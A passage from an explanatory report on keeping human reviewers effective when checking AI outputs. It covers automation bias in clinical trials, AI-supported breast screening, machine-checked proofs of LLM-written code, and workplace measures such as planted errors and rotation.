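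A related method, selective prediction, hides the AI's answer when it is likely to be wrong and leaves the person to decide. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 259 American clinicians treating written cases of acute respiratory failure. An AI (not an LLM) estimated how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Some clinicians saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the predictions likely to do harm. The results below cover only those predictions.

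| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Gave a treatment the patient didn't need | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed a treatment the patient needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions got rid of the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed ones. Many clinicians seem to have taken a deferral to mean that the patient was healthy, even though they had confirmed that it didn't. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that clinicians thought more readily of the conditions still on the screen. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. Training might therefore help, although the two groups also differed in other ways.

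A real system would probably do worse, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to hide. For this illness, undertreatment may also be more dangerous than overtreatment. A hospital that sets its LLM to leave low-confidence sections of a draft blank should therefore check whether doctors fill them in or read them as "nothing to report".

### A different job for the reader

The strongest evidence for a redesigned role comes from the Swedish breast-screening trial. An AI system first scored each mammogram for cancer risk. One radiologist then read every mammogram, and a second read only those with the highest scores, rather than all of them. The AI also marked suspicious areas to help the radiologists.

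*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports that screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, with no increase in false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI support cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to a January 2026 report by ecancer. That is close to the 50% maximum, which would come from reading every mammogram once instead of twice.

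The other cancers were diagnosed between screenings. There were 12% fewer of these with AI, but the difference could be due to chance. A programme can raise the share of cancers it finds by detecting more tumours that would never have caused harm, so a clear fall in the cancers that screening misses would be better evidence of a benefit to patients.

The system wasn't an LLM, and the trial changed both the number of readers and the information they saw, so it can't show which change helped. Radiologists also look for one disease in one kind of image, and a missed cancer is usually found within a few years. An office that sends out LLM-drafted letters rarely gets such a reliable count of the errors its reviewers missed. Still, the trial tested the whole arrangement on real patients, which few studies of LLM review have done. It also suggests that a second reviewer could do something other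 than reread everything.

### Checking the specification

In software, people can sometimes state what the code must do and have a machine check it, instead of reading the code themselves. An ordinary test checks only a few chosen inputs, which is why the silent errors in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment were missed. A mathematical proof can cover every input of a given kind. The model writes both the code and the proof, and a proof checker accepts the proof only if each step follows from the ones before. The proof's length and persuasiveness don't matter, because no person has to judge it.

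Formal verification used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reports that, in a project with its partner Theorem, Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. For some libraries, Claude had to fix bugs first.

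People must still review the specification, the precise statement of what has been proved. In the programming task, for example, the code was meant to add up a member's charges but ignored refunds. If the specification requires only that the balance equal the sum of the charges, the faulty code satisfies it and the proof is valid. A reviewer has to notice that the specification leaves out refunds. Reviewers are worst at catching omissions, but here they have to check only a few lines rather than a few thousand.

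Specifications can also cover less than they seem to. One of Anthropic's proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't show whether the programs give the right answer or what happens with larger inputs.

Outside software, automated checking works only for the parts of a task that someone can state exactly. A program can check that a cited case exists or that a benefit payment matches the official rates, but no one can write a specification for a kind and sensible reply to a worried patient. Automating the checks that can be specified would leave the reviewer more time for the rest.

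### Changing the reviewer's conditions

Several of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues list concern the workplace more than the review interface. These remedies draw on research about automation and attention, but most remain proposals for LLM review. The table adds the closest evidence from LLMs and other AI tools.

| Measure | Evidence so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plant errors in live work to see who catches them | Works for measuring catch rates in experiments; only proposed as a routine check | Surveillance, and the risk that a planted error goes out |
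| Rotate people between assisted and unassisted work | Proposed; Polish colonoscopy doctors alternated and still did worse unaided | Lower output |
| Enforce breaks and share long tasks | Proposed; Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session | More staff, more handovers |
| Protect time for each review | Indirect support from an experiment with pathologists | More staff or fewer outputs |
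| Reward accuracy instead of volume | Some support from online experiments | Someone has to measure accuracy |
| Separate reviewers from those who gain by approval | Proposed | Reviewers may know less about the work |

Reviewers need protected time partly because careful checking may not fit into the time they are given. In the benefits office where one reviewer had a morning for 40 letters, checking every letter against its file would take almost 15 hours, so finishing in a morning would take four reviewers. There is also some evidence that people rely more on the model when they are rushed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI. When the AI's suggestion was 10 points higher, their final estimate was about 4.1 points higher without time pressure and 4.8 points higher with it. The difference was small,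 though real deadlines may be harsher.

Rewarding accuracy can also help. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that in one condition, people without AI advice declined to answer 35% of the time, compared with 1% for those who had it. Paying for accuracy raised the second figure only to 7%, but it also made people override the advice more often and get more answers right. An office that ranks reviewers by how many letters they clear rewards volume instead of accuracy. Permission to refuse is of little use under such a ranking, or where whoever rejects a draft has to write the replacement. Passing rejected drafts to a colleague with time set aside for them would make it easier for reviewers to refuse, though claimants might wait longer.

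Separating roles matters most in programming, where the developer who set an agent to work is often the only person who looks at its code. That developer wants the task finished, but also knows what the code is for, which an outside reviewer would need time to learn.

Rotation would keep people in practice with a moderate loss of output. If the eye surgeons wrote their own replies one day in five, they would answer about 9% fewer messages, at the speeds measured in the experiment. The benefit may be limited, though, since the Polish doctors regularly did unaided examinations and still found fewer growths.

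Planted errors would measure the catch rate, give reviewers immediate feedback and make errors less rare, which might keep people alert. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing a planted error could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. The clinic with 200 drafts a day might plant errors in four of them. After a week of 20 planted errors, a doctor who caught a third could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 13% to 54%. After a month the range would still be about 23% to 44%. The team's combined results would therefore be useful long before there was enough data to judge any one doctor fairly.

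Someone must also make sure that planted errors never reach a patient. They must keep inventing new kinds of error to plant, because otherwise reviewers will learn to spot the familiar kinds and may miss others.

The inventory also includes tracking how long people take, how often they overrule the model and whether they ask for more information. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, that an employer could use the data to judge performance, and that people may change how they work to improve their numbers. A reviewer who knows that fast approvals look bad can leave the window open for two minutes before approving. An employer could reduce these problems by reporting results only for teams and not using them in decisions about pay or discipline, but it would then need another way to deal with a reviewer who never reads the outputs.
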